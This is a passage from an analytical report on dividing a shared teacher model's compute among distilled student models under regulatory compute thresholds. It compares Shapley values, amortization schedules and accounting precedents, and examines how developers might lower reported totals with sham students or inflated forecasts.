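Condition 3 is the most doubtful for a teacher. A and C need the same trained teacher, so they always add the same teacher-training compute, but C draws five times as many tokens and has ten times as many parameters. Condition 3 assumes that equal need justifies equal shares despite unequal use, and this is the point on which the equal and proportional rules differ.

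Condition 4 allows the developer to divide training compute and generation compute separately, as in the table above. This is reasonable once both amounts are fixed, but a developer often uses more of one to reduce the other, for example by training a better teacher in order to discard fewer of its outputs. A single decision then determines both amounts, and it is less clear that they should be divided separately.

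The average also gives every order the same weight. If the developer built the teacher for C and thought of A only later, the average still includes orders in which A comes first, though they were never going to happen. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, mention a variant that accounts for known precedence and gives some users more weight than others. This variant could reflect the developer's actual plan, but someone would have to establish what that plan was, and developers would have an incentive to misreport it.

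### Students or tokens as users

The four conditions do not determine what counts as a user. The calculation above treats each student as one user. If each draw of one token by one student is a separate user instead, there are 1.5 trillion users. They all depend on the teacher equally, so each user's share of the teacher's training compute is 6 × 10¹² FLOP. C accounts for a trillion of these users, so its share is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The split of generation compute does not change, and C's total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

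Both totals for C are Shapley values, and both meet all four conditions. For teacher training, an equal split is the Shapley value when students are the users, and a split in proportion to draws is the Shapley value when tokens are the users. Choosing between the two rules therefore means choosing which unit to treat as the user, and the theory doesn't settle that choice.

The teacher's compute can also be divided among training runs, which Lambert and Luccioni count when they calculate break-even numbers. If the developer made nine trial runs of C before the final one, there are twelve runs in all, and each run's share of the teacher's training is 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP. C's share is 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP if it includes only the final run, or 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it also includes the trials.

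### What the students would have needed without the teacher

*Airport Problems* (2014), a survey of the research that followed from the runway case, starts by requiring that no user pay more than it would alone. It also requires every user to bear some of the cost, which the incremental rule violates whenever C comes before A or B. All the shares of the pool calculated so far stay within the upper limit, if each student would have needed its own teacher when trained alone. A alone would then have needed 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the pool.

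But a sensible developer that needed only A would train it on ordinary text for longer instead of training that teacher. If distillation gives a threefold gain, the largest that Busbridge and colleagues report, A would need an extra 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP to match its distilled performance without the teacher, B 1.44 × 10²⁴ and C 7.2 × 10²⁴. A's Shapley share of 3.07 × 10²⁴ is more than eight times the compute that distillation saves on A.

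The extra compute for A, B and C is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the pool, so the teacher would not have been worth training for them alone. Adding D, which is like C, raises the sum to 1.62 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the pool, so the teacher becomes worth training. We can recalculate the Shapley value by assuming that every group of students chooses the option that takes less compute. Any group with both C and D then uses the teacher, and any other group trains on ordinary text.

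A then adds 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP unless C and D have both arrived before it, in which case it adds nothing. That happens in a third of all orders, so A's share is two thirds of 3.6 × 10²³, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. B's share is 9.6 × 10²³ by the same reasoning, and C and D divide the remaining 8.8 × 10²⁴ equally. The totals for the four students, in FLOP, are:

| Student | Proportional rule | Shapley value, teacher always needed | Shapley value, ordinary training possible |
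|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.8 × 10²³ | 2.48 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²³ |
| B | 1.92 × 10²⁴ | 3.05 × 10²⁴ | 1.68 × 10²⁴ |
| C | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.28 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |
| D | 7.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.28 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 × 10²⁴ |

The last column is the most convincing division of the teacher's compute, since no student's share exceeds the compute it saves and most of the total is assigned to the large students that justified the teacher. It is also the hardest to calculate because, like any division by benefit, it depends on an estimate of how each student would have turned out without the teacher.

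### Rules that reward early use

A Shapley share still changes whenever a student model arrives. Zhang and colleagues looked for rules that divide the cost among the users present at each moment and meet three requirements: shares never rise as others join, nobody gains by arriving later, and each user's average share over all arrival orders equals their Shapley value. They proved that such a rule exists whenever the total cost does not fall as users join.

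Their basic rule covers a cost that is incurred either in full or not at all, such as teacher training. The rule keeps an artificial order of users alongside the real one and assigns the whole cost to the user who triggers it in the artificial order. Each newcomer enters that order at the earliest place where it would trigger the cost. Any student can trigger teacher training, so each new student goes to the front and takes over the entire 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the student that arrived just before it.

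The rule meets all three requirements, since each student is equally likely to come last in a random order and a third of 9 × 10²⁴ is the Shapley share. But if C is the newest student, its total is at least 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and when D arrives, C's total falls to 4.6 × 10²⁴ or less. *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (2025) raises this problem for the related case of dividing gains, where only one order happens and the division in that order may be far from the Shapley value. A rule that is fair only on average is of little use to a provider whose legal duties depend on a single figure.

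### Sham students

D was a real model, but a developer could also train a student just to dilute the shares. Under the proportional rule, this sham student would need to draw 62.5 billion tokens to bring C down to the threshold, the same number as in a hidden draw. A model with 10 million parameters could train on that many tokens with 3.75 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a millionth of C's own compute, which would cost about $5 at the same chip price and speed as before. Training ten such models, each on all the kept text, would cost around $800 and cut C's total to 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

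The Shapley value with students as users is even easier to manipulate, because a sham student needs only one token. If C were the teacher's only student, its total would be 1.36 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding one sham student would remove half of the teacher's training compute from C's share and lower C's total to 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the proportional rule, the sham student would have to draw more than 560 billion tokens to bring C below the threshold.

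A minimum size for students would help only a little. If only models with at least 10²³ FLOP of their own compute counted, a sham student would cost about $140,000, less than 3 percent of what C's own training cost. Counting only released models would not help much either, since a company can release a bad model.

Economists have studied the same trick, which they call using false identities, mostly in settings that involve payments. Burnat and Davidson consider payments to people who supply training data. Two suppliers whose data are useful only in combination each receive half of the payment. If one of them splits its data between two accounts, and all three parts are needed, each account receives a third, so that supplier gets two thirds. Burnat and Davidson prove that no rule can both pay exact Shapley values to the reported identities and remove the incentive to split.

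When costs are divided, the same arithmetic has the opposite effect on the owner. Suppose two companies with one student each share a teacher, and one of them adds a sham student. Its combined share of teacher training rises from a half to two thirds, while the share of each of its models falls to a third. A company that pays by share loses money this way, but a company that wants to keep a model under a compute threshold gains, because the law applies the threshold to each model separately and the compute assigned to the sham student doesn't matter.

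A company can save money by inventing fake users if the real ones are free to leave. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) shows that this can happen when a cost that is the same for any group of users, such as the cost of training a teacher, is divided equally among those willing to pay. Suppose one company would pay for the whole teacher if necessary, and two others would pay at most 30 percent each. An equal three-way split would charge each company 33 percent, so the two others leave and the first company pays everything. If the first company invents a fourth user, each share falls to 25 percent, the others stay, and the first company pays two shares, or 50 percent.

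Mazorra (2023), in *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods*, proves that if a rule excludes the trick and meets several other standard conditions, its worst outcomes fall short of the best possible ones by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of users.

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to treat copies and near-copies as one user before calculating shares. In their tests on artificial data, suppliers who submitted duplicates earned 1.74 times the honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times under the modified rule. The method identifies duplicates by their similarity, so it cannot detect a supplier who divides different data between two accounts. Detecting that requires evidence of who owns the accounts.

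Checking for similarity would not expose a sham student either, because a model with 10 million parameters is very different from C. Checking ownership would, but if all of a company's students count as one user, a company that owns A, B and C is assigned the whole pool and still has to divide it among the three models.

### Precedents in data centres

Nobody seems to have applied the Shapley value to a shared teacher, but computer scientists have used it to divide the energy use and carbon emissions of shared machines. *FaasMeter* (2024) measures the energy used by small programs that run on the same cloud server. It divides the power the server draws when idle evenly among the programs. Training a teacher similarly takes a fixed amount of compute, so this precedent supports dividing that compute equally among the models trained on it.

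The most developed example is *Fair-CO2* (Han, Kakadia and colleagues, 2025), a system for dividing a data centre's carbon emissions among its users. The paper takes the Shapley value as the correct division and measures how far other methods depart from it. An operator must buy enough servers for the busiest moment, so a program that runs at peak times requires more servers to be bought than one that runs at night. Common methods ignore this and divide the carbon from making the servers in proportion to the capacity each program reserves and how long it runs.

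In 10,000 simulated schedules, a program's share under the common method differed from its Shapley value by about 80 percent on average. For the worst-treated program in a schedule, the average difference was 279 percent. The approximation in *Fair-CO2* reduced these figures to 19 and 55 percent. These results show that the choice of rule can matter as much for servers as it does for C, but they can't show that the Shapley value is fairer, because the comparison assumes it is correct.

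The approximation is necessary because the number of possible groups doubles with every additional user, and a large data centre runs millions of programs. Han and colleagues therefore treat periods of time as the users. The capacity needed for several periods is the capacity needed for the busiest one. This matches the cost structure of the runway, so a short formula can replace the list of groups. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) instead uses a neural network to divide carbon responsibility among thousands of participants in a power grid within five minutes.

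A teacher's developer has less need for such methods. Twenty students form about a million groups, and a laptop can check them all even when ordinary training is an alternative and the airport rule does not apply.

The developer's greater difficulty is not knowing which students are still to come. Han and colleagues face the same problem because they could calculate true Shapley values for a server's whole life only after it was retired. They first spread the carbon from making the server evenly over its expected lifetime, then apply the Shapley value within each month. To produce live figures, they forecast demand, and in a nine-day test the forecasts changed the carbon figures by only 2.3 percent on average. Unlike demand in a data centre, the arrival of new students does not follow daily and weekly patterns.

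## Amortization schedules when the number of students is unknown

A developer that has finished its first student may not know whether the teacher will be used for two more or twenty. The 1/n factor inferred from the compute formula of Busbridge and colleagues requires the final number of students, and recalculating proportional shares for each new student changes figures that providers have already reported. Companies have a similar problem with machines, patents and films, which they pay for once and use for an uncertain length of time. Accountants use an amortization schedule, a rule fixed in advance for charging a past expenditure to successive users.

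### How accountants spread a cost

Lamden, Gerboth and McRae (1975), in *Accounting for depreciable assets*, describe how a company records an asset's cost, then reduces that amount, eventually to zero, by charging parts of it as expenses over the asset's useful life. Accountants usually call this depreciation for physical assets and amortization for intangible ones, such as patents. The charges divide up the original cost and are not meant to track the asset's market value.

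The international standard for intangible assets, which the Australian Accounting Standards Board (AASB) publishes as *Intangible assets with finite useful lives*, lists three amortization methods. The straight-line method charges the same amount every year. The diminishing-balance method charges a fixed fraction of the remaining balance, so the charges shrink. The units-of-production method charges by output. A company should choose the method that matches how it uses up the asset's benefits, or the straight-line method if it cannot determine this reliably. It must review its choice at least once a year.

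When a company uses up an intangible asset in making other assets, the amortization charge becomes part of the cost of those assets, much as part of a teacher's compute might become part of a student's. Accounting standards deal with money, not FLOP, so applying them to a teacher is only an analogy. In the hypothetical case, the pool of 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to the purchase price, and the students to years or units of output.

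### Schedules that need a forecast

Suppose the developer expects the teacher to serve ten students and assigns each an equal share of the pool, 10²⁴ FLOP. With their own compute included, the totals for A, B and C are 1.18 × 10²⁴, 1.72 × 10²⁴ and 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever order they are trained in. If no other students follow, the remaining 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the pool appears in no student's total. If twenty students are trained and the developer keeps assigning each the same amount, the shares add up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the pool.

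Companies avoid charging more than an asset's original cost by stopping when its recorded cost reaches zero. Under the same rule, a schedule that spreads a teacher's compute over ten students would assign none to an eleventh, even one identical to the tenth.

The second schedule assigns compute by use, like the units-of-production method. If the developer expects all students together to draw 10 trillion tokens over the teacher's lifetime, the rate is 10¹² FLOP per token. A, B and C are assigned 2 × 10²³, 3 × 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, which brings their totals to 3.8 × 10²³, 1.02 × 10²⁴ and 4.6 × 10²⁴. These match the lower totals under the European Commission's rule for private data, but only because the rate happens to equal the generation compute per kept token. The three students have drawn 15 percent of the expected tokens, so 85 percent of the pool remains unassigned.

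Charging by use can leave a large balance for a long time if use starts slowly. The international standard once included a sentence discouraging any method that charged less by a given date than the straight-line method. According to Better Regulation's *Intangible assets with finite useful lives* (2020), companies took this to rule out the units-of-production method, and the standard-setters removed the sentence in 2008.

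Film companies offer a close parallel, because a film costs a lot before its release and then earns money for years from uses that are hard to predict. The American rules, reproduced by the accounting firm PwC, set the charge for a year at:

uncharged cost at the start of the year × revenue this year ÷ expected revenue from the start of the year onward

The company updates its forecast at each reporting date. A new forecast changes the charges from the start of the current year but not the charges for earlier years.

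Tokens can replace revenue in this formula, and they are a better basis for allocating a teacher's compute. Revenue also depends on prices, selling and other inputs, which is a reason AASB gives for discouraging its use in amortizing intangible assets. Suppose A and B train in the first year, when the forecast is still 10 trillion tokens, and together carry 5 × 10²³ FLOP. At the start of the second year, 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP remain. If the developer now expects only 2 trillion more tokens, the rate rises to 4.75 × 10¹² FLOP per token, and C's total is 8.35 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If it expects C to be the last student, C carries the entire balance, and its total is 1.31 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the threshold. In that case, C carries 9.5 times as much teacher compute per token as A and B did, because the developer's first forecast was too high.

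The third schedule charges by calendar time. Suppose the teacher has an expected useful life of two years, and the students finished in each year share that year's charge of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP equally. If A and B finish in the first year and C in the second, their totals are 2.68 × 10²⁴, 3.22 × 10²⁴ and 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If C instead finishes just before the end of the first year, its total falls to 5.27 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the second year's charge is not assigned to any student.

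A developer could also assign more of the pool to the first year, because teachers go out of date. With 70 percent in the first year and 30 percent in the second, C's total is 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when it finishes in the second year. Lamden and colleagues give the standard argument for such schedules, which is that a rational buyer values an asset's near-term services more than its later ones.

### Schedules that need no forecast

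The simplest schedule assigns the whole pool to the first student, as the incremental rule does if the teacher writes all its text in advance. The assigned amounts add up to the pool and never change, but if A is the first student, A exceeds the threshold while C, which is ten times as large, does not.

A developer could instead divide the pool equally among the students it has trained so far and charge only the newest one. The first student carries the whole pool, the second half of it, the third a third, and the k-th student 1/k. Each charge looks reasonable on the day, but earlier students get no refund when later ones arrive. The sum of the charges therefore exceeds the pool from the second student onward:

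| Students | Sum of the charges, in pools |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.83 |
| 10 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 5.19 |

The sum grows slowly but without limit, because each doubling of the number of students adds at least half a pool. The third and fourth students are each assigned at least a quarter of the pool, the next four at least an eighth, and the eight after them at least a sixteenth, so each group adds at least half a pool.

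The opposite approach is to charge each student half of what remains. A, B and C carry 5 × 10²⁴, 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, leaving 1.25 × 10²⁴ uncharged. The charges never exceed the pool, however many students arrive, and after ten students only about 0.1 percent remains. But the first student carries 512 times as much as the tenth. Charging a tenth of the remainder each time reduces that ratio to about 2.6 but leaves 35 percent of the pool uncharged after ten students.

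A schedule must charge students unequally if it sets charges permanently, has no limit on the number of students and never charges more than the pool in total. The charges must eventually shrink toward zero, because otherwise enough students would push their sum past the pool. Such a schedule therefore rewards waiting, as the incremental rule does.

Zhang and colleagues' rules avoid this. *Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games*, which covers the division of gains, goes further and requires that the earlier of two equal contributors receive more.

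The last schedule restates every share whenever a student arrives. A's share is 10²⁵ FLOP when it is the only student, 5 × 10²⁴ after B arrives and 3.33 × 10²⁴ after C arrives. This schedule needs no forecast and gives identical students equal shares, which always add up to the pool. But A starts above the threshold and falls below it only when B arrives. Accountants generally avoid such restatements when a forecast turns out to be wrong. The film rules, for example, put the whole correction on the current and later years.

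### Why no schedule can meet all three conditions

Each of these schedules has a flaw that another schedule avoids. A better schedule could not remove all the flaws, because three desirable conditions conflict:

- Exhaustive: the shares add up exactly to the pool.
- Final: a student's share never changes after it is set.
- Equal: identical students have identical shares.

Suppose all students are identical and the developer sets the first student's share, s, before knowing whether there will be a second. If there is no second student, an exhaustive rule requires s to equal the whole pool. If there is one, the first share is still s because the rule is final, and the second is also s because the rule is equal. The two shares must add up to the pool, so s must be half of it, which contradicts the first case unless the pool is zero.

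The same argument applies to any two numbers of students, such as ten and twenty. It also applies to charges per token, since one fixed rate cannot recover the same pool from two different token totals. Any two of the three conditions can still be met at once.

The table shows which conditions fail, assuming the students arrive in the order A, B, C. The totals are in FLOP and include each student's own compute.

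| Schedule | A | B | C | Part of pool charged | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the first student | 1.018 × 10²⁵ | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 100% | Equal |
| Equal parts for ten expected students | 1.18 × 10²⁴ | 1.72 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 30% | Exhaustive |
| Fixed rate per token | 3.8 × 10²³ | 1.02 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 15% | Exhaustive |
| Calendar time, two equal years | 2.68 × 10²⁴ | 3.22 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 100% | Equal; also exhaustive if a year has no students |
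| 1/k to the k-th student | 1.018 × 10²⁵ | 5.72 × 10²⁴ | 6.93 × 10²⁴ | 183% | Exhaustive and equal |
| Half of the remainder | 5.18 × 10²⁴ | 3.22 × 10²⁴ | 4.85 × 10²⁴ | 87.5% | Equal, and exhaustive by a shrinking amount |
| Restated equal shares | 3.51 × 10²⁴ | 4.05 × 10²⁴ | 6.93 × 10²⁴ | 100% | Final |

Under the calendar schedule, shares become final only at the end of the year, when the developer knows how many students to divide that year's charge among. Revising a forecast for future students only, as film companies do, can make the charges add up to the pool if the last forecast is right, but identical students no longer receive the same charge.

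A, the smallest of the three, exceeds the threshold under two of the schedules in the table, but C does not exceed it under any. If C came first, it would exceed the threshold under the same two schedules.

The conflict disappears if the number of students is certain. AASB mentions contracts that limit an asset's use to a set number of years or units. A developer could similarly commit to training exactly ten students and then retiring the teacher. Assigning each student a tenth of the teacher's compute would meet all three conditions, as long as the developer trained all ten.

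Compute that grows in proportion to the number of students causes no conflict either. Suppose the pool consists of a fixed amount F plus an amount g for each student. If each of n students is assigned the same fixed share s, then n × s = F + n × g can hold for every n only if F is zero. On-policy distillation comes close to this for generation compute, because the teacher does separate work for each student, but teacher training makes up most of the pool and remains fixed.

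Zhang and colleagues note a related exception: if having more users already present never reduces the cost a new user adds, charging each user the cost it adds meets the paper's requirements, and no charge needs later revision. A shared teacher has the opposite pattern, because the first student requires the whole training run and later students require no further teacher training.

Charges under a final and equal rule can also add up to the full pool on average, even though they don't in individual cases. Suppose a teacher is equally likely to serve five or fifteen students, and each is charged a tenth of the pool. The charges total half the pool in one case and one and a half times the pool in the other, so the average is exactly one pool. In an energy inventory covering many teachers, such errors would largely cancel if the forecasts were unbiased, but not if developers had a reason to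 forecast too many students.

### Forecasts chosen to lower a count

Developers have a reason to inflate the forecast, because a higher forecast lowers every early student's share. In the hypothetical case, forecasting two students keeps C below the threshold. Under the rate per token, C stays below the threshold if the forecast exceeds about 1.56 trillion tokens, only 4 percent more than the three students actually draw. Inflating a forecast also takes less effort than creating a sham student, which the developer would have to train.

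In company accounts, changing a forecast can have a large effect. Meta previously spread the cost of its servers and network equipment over four to five years, but in January 2025 it extended the period to 5.5 years for some equipment (Fortune, 2025). According to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, this lowered Meta's 2025 depreciation expense by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion.

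The change does not prove that Meta chose the forecast to raise its profit. The National Law Review reports that Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers in the same year, so large companies with similar equipment reached different conclusions. The investor Michael Burry argues that many technology companies overestimate how long their equipment will last, and estimates that realistic figures could reduce reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years. The chipmaker Nvidia replies that its customers base their estimates of four to six years on how long they actually use the chips. Fortune quotes one estimate that the chips' economic life is only one or two years. Experts disagree this much about equipment that companies have bought for years, so forecasts of how many students a new teacher will serve are unlikely to be more reliable.

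Switching methods can have the same effect as changing a forecast. When Lamden and colleagues surveyed companies in the 1970s, most changes of depreciation method raised earnings in the year of the change. Some companies openly said they switched partly to avoid burdensome charges.

The film rules limit optimistic forecasts. A company normally counts revenue from no more than ten years after a film's release. It needs persuasive evidence or a record of past sales before it counts revenue from a particular market, and it cannot count revenue from unproven technologies. Under a comparable rule for teacher models, a developer might count only students that already have a budget and a training plan.

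Such a rule would hardly affect C's legal status in the hypothetical case, because a plan for one additional student would be enough to keep C below the threshold. The rule would matter more for a larger teacher. With a pool of 10²⁶ FLOP, C would stay below the threshold only if the developer expected at least 16 students, and few developers could show evidence of that many.

Developers could also check their forecasts against past experience. Lamden and colleagues recommend that expected lives agree with reliable averages for similar assets, and describe methods borrowed from life insurance that estimate how many assets survive to each age. But they quote the accountant George May's objection that most human deaths have gradual and foreseeable causes, whereas industrial equipment is often retired because of outside events such as obsolescence. This objection applies even more strongly to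 teacher models. A developer may have trained only a handful, and a competitor's new model can make any of them obsolete.

### When the teacher is replaced or the dataset grows

Suppose the developer expected ten students, has trained A, B and C, and now replaces the teacher with a better one. The remaining 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP could go to several places:

| Treatment of the remainder | Result |
|---|---|
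| Leave it with the developer | No student's total changes |
| Charge it to C as the last student | C's total rises to 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Divide it among A, B and C | Each student's share rises from 10²⁴ to 3.33 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Add it to the new teacher's pool | Future students carry compute from a teacher they never used |

If the new teacher also has a pool of 10²⁵ FLOP and ten expected students, adding the old teacher's remainder to that pool raises each student's share from 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is reasonable only if the old teacher contributed to the new one, for example by supplying its initial weights or some of its training data.

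Film companies use the first treatment. When a company abandons a film, it writes off any cost it has not yet charged, which lowers its profit immediately. Lamden and colleagues also advise against allowing for unpredictable events, such as revolutionary changes in technology, when estimating an asset's life, so even a careful forecast can leave some of the cost uncharged.

A financial write-off still appears in the company's results, and the owners bear the loss, but written-off compute disappears from the record if a developer reports only its students' compute. To keep the total visible, the developer would need a separate account for compute not yet assigned to any student. After A, B and C, its balance would be 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. After twenty students at 10²⁴ FLOP each, it would be −10²⁵ FLOP, meaning that the students' figures together count the pool twice.

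Developers could also abuse write-offs. Once a film company writes down a film, it is not allowed to restore the amount later. Under the same rule, a developer could retire a teacher on paper, write off the compute not yet assigned to students, and then use the teacher to train another student that is assigned none of it. Film companies have a reason not to do this because a write-off reduces their reported profit, but a developer trying to stay below a compute threshold does not. A rule for teachers would therefore have to restore the written-off compute if the teacher were used again.

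Stopping the charges once the pool reaches zero creates another way to avoid them. Under the rate per token, ten throwaway models that each draw a trillion tokens would use up the entire forecast of 10 trillion, and every later student would be charged nothing. The ten sham students from the earlier example, which cost about $800 to train, could be used for this.

Developers also extend datasets after some students have used them. The American film rules add the cost of significant changes to the film's uncharged cost. Dubbing, subtitling, reformatting and inserting existing footage do not count as significant. By analogy, generating a large amount of new text would change a dataset's schedule, but converting the dataset to a new file format would not.

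Suppose A and B have drawn 500 billion tokens at the original rate, leaving 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to divide over the 9.5 trillion tokens still expected to be drawn. The developer then generates more text with another 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If expected use stays the same, the rate rises by a fifth, to 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, and C is assigned 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rate would stay the same only if the new text raised expected remaining use to 11.4 trillion tokens.

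The higher rate applies to C even if C uses none of the new text. A separate schedule for the extension avoids this, but only if the developer can tell which students used which part. If the developer mixes old and new text before every training run, a single schedule is easier to apply.

### Whether a schedule can be right or wrong

The accounting scholar Arthur Thomas argued in 1969 that every allocation of this kind is arbitrary. He required a method to divide exactly the amount available, and an accountant had to be able to specify it in advance and defend it against all alternatives. Lamden and colleagues set out the argument at length.

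An accountant who wants to divide the cost of a machine without simply following custom has to choose a basis, such as years, operating hours or units produced, and then decide how much of the cost to assign to each year, hour or unit. Even assigning the same amount to every hour needs a justification. If that justification relies on some other feature of the machine, the choice of that feature needs a justification too.

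Thomas thought the only way to stop this regress was to divide the cost according to the revenue the machine contributes in each period. But a machine earns revenue only together with workers, materials, buildings and other machines. If these inputs affect one another's results, no observation can show how much of the revenue came from the machine alone. In a second study in 1974, Thomas called such allocations incorrigible, meaning that no fact about the world can confirm or refute them.

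The same argument applies to a shared teacher. A developer that assigns 10¹² FLOP to each token has to explain why every token should get the same amount when some are hard mathematics and others are routine text. It could weight the tokens by how much they improve the student, but the teacher's part of the improvement is hard to isolate, which is a problem for any division by capability gained. An auditor can check that the pool was 10²⁵ FLOP, that C drew a trillion tokens, and later whether the forecast of 10 trillion was right, but could not establish by any measurement that C's true share was 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 3.33 × 10²⁴.

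Callen (1977), in *Financial Cost Allocations*, replied that the Shapley value can give a defensible allocation even when assets affect one another's results. In Callen's example, two projects do better together than separately. First-year depreciation is $178 for project A alone, $54 for project B alone, and $227 for the two together. Project A's share is $178 if it is counted first and $173 if it is added to B. The Shapley value is the average, about $175. Accountants who accept three conditions similar to Shapley's must use this division, because no other satisfies all three.

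Callen's reply moves the disagreement from the shares themselves to the conditions an allocation method should meet, and Callen concedes that Thomas is probably right if no method can be uniquely justified. The reply helps less when a teacher's future students are unknown, because Callen's method needs a complete list of projects and the developer's list is still growing. It also leaves open whether to treat students or tokens as the users.

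Lamden and colleagues are more practical. They accept that existing methods rest on convention, but consider Thomas's demand extreme because probably no accounting method could meet it. They think the profession can still agree on a purpose and then investigate which method serves it best when. They compare this to measuring intelligence by test scores, where psychologists agree on a definition and apply it consistently.

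One proposed criterion is to charge an asset's cost in proportion to whatever makes it less useful. A bus wears out with use, so miles traveled are a sensible basis. A teacher model mostly loses its usefulness when better models appear, not by generating text, so calendar time fits this criterion better than tokens do, even though a charge per token seems fairer to a student that uses little text. The criterion helps narrow the choice only for people who already agree that wear and obsolescence should decide it.

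Thomas also accepted that an arbitrary allocation can be very useful for a specific purpose, and proposed measuring how much the choice of method matters. A recipient's "range of ambiguity" is the range of amounts that different methods would assign to it. Under the schedules in the table, C's share of the pool ranges from zero to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it arrives last, and could be the entire 10²⁵ FLOP if it arrives first. Reporting this range alongside a student's total would show a regulator how much of the total depends on the schedule.

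The debate has produced no agreed solution. In *Matching and incorrigibility*, Grinyer and Kouhy still describe the arbitrary division of costs as an unresolved problem and propose gradual changes within existing accounting practice instead of a radically new system.

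## Open datasets that anyone can reuse indefinitely

Once a developer publishes its teacher's text, it can no longer list every model trained on it so far, as it could while the text was private. Anyone can download the files, train on them without telling the developer, and pass on copies, often mixed with other data or rewritten. There is also no sound basis for forecasting future users.

Training on a dataset also doesn't use it up, so one developer's run leaves just as much for others. A further student adds no compute to the shared pool, so the incremental rule assigns it none, and an equal share shrinks toward zero as students accumulate. If the developer in the hypothetical case publishes the kept text and 1,000 students eventually train on it, an equal share of the pool falls from 3.33 × 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, but nobody would know when the number of students had reached 1,000.

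### Three datasets and their known users

| Dataset | Teacher | Size | Generation compute | Some models trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion tokens | over 10,000 H100 GPU-hours | Cosmo-1B, SmolLM |
| OpenThoughts3 | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million answers | about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP (estimate) | OpenThinker3-7B |
| SYNTH | fine-tuned models | almost 80 billion tokens | 6,145 H100 GPU-hours | PleIAs's four models |

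Hugging Face published Cosmopedia, a dataset of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories generated by Mixtral. According to Hugging Face's *Smol, multilingual, long-context reasoner*, the SmolLM models were trained on a later version of Cosmopedia, together with educational web pages and Python code. Niklaus and colleagues trained one test model on Cosmopedia itself, a second on a mix of Cosmopedia and other synthetic text, and a third on a version of Cosmopedia rewritten by another model. Dividing Mixtral's compute among all these models would require tracing it through the mixing and the rewriting.

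Developers can also borrow a dataset's method without using its text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese dataset of 9.3 billion tokens whose design was inspired by Cosmopedia. Generating it took about 48,000 hours on Nvidia A40 chips and 14,400 kWh. Models trained on it benefit from Cosmopedia but draw none of its tokens, so a division by tokens drawn would assign them none of Cosmopedia's compute.

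*OpenThoughts* presents a series of open datasets for training reasoning models. For the third dataset, the developers selected 75,000 questions and had QwQ-32B answer each one 16 times. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The developers also ran more than 1,000 experiments to design the dataset, so if each one trained a model, OpenThinker3-7B is one of many students.

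A list of the models trained on an open dataset can quickly become incomplete. In September 2026, PleIAs divided the compute used to generate the SYNTH dataset among four models, but Niklaus and colleagues had already reported another model trained on it in April, a test model with 1.2 billion parameters.

The four models did not use the dataset equally either. According to *It's All Training*, the largest trained on about 50 billion tokens, less than one pass, while the others trained on 158 to 199 billion. If those three used the whole dataset and each token counts only once per model, even if repeated, the largest model's share falls from 1,536 GPU-hours to about 1,060, and each of the others' rises to about 1,700.

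### What downloads and model pages reveal

Download counts are a poor substitute for a list of students. Hugging Face shows 92,200 downloads for OpenThoughts-114k, an earlier dataset in the series, and 91 for OpenThinker-32B, a model trained on it. The site normally shows downloads for about the past month. A team may download the same files again for every run, or download them once and train fifty models. Some people download the data just to look at it. If each download counted as a student, an equal share of the hypothetical pool would be about 10²⁰ FLOP.

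Download counts show that interest in a dataset can last. An older copy of Hugging Face's *Cosmopedia* page shows 10,400 downloads and a later Hugging Face listing shows 15,200, although Hugging Face last updated the dataset in August 2024.

Model pages are more informative. OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker-32B* page lists the training dataset, the teacher (DeepSeek-R1) and the model the developers started from. It also links to 18 models that others made from OpenThinker-32B: one fine-tuned version, one merged model and 16 quantized copies. These models depend on the dataset even if their makers never downloaded it.

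But developers choose whether to declare the datasets they trained on, and a company that keeps a model private has no reason to publish a page for it. The name of a dataset also doesn't show how many of its tokens the model was trained on. Another account has uploaded a copy of OpenThoughts3 with the description OpenThoughts wrote, and downloads of that copy are not included in the original's count. Hugging Face lists about 1.13 million datasets, so nobody could find all such copies by hand.

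### Reasons for charging users nothing

The European Commission exempts public synthetic data because it "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". It is reasonable not to make providers count compute they cannot identify, and for many web pages, such as those with OpenAI's answers in DeepSeek's training data, they cannot tell whether a model wrote the text. This reason does not apply to Cosmopedia, whose publisher names the model that wrote it.

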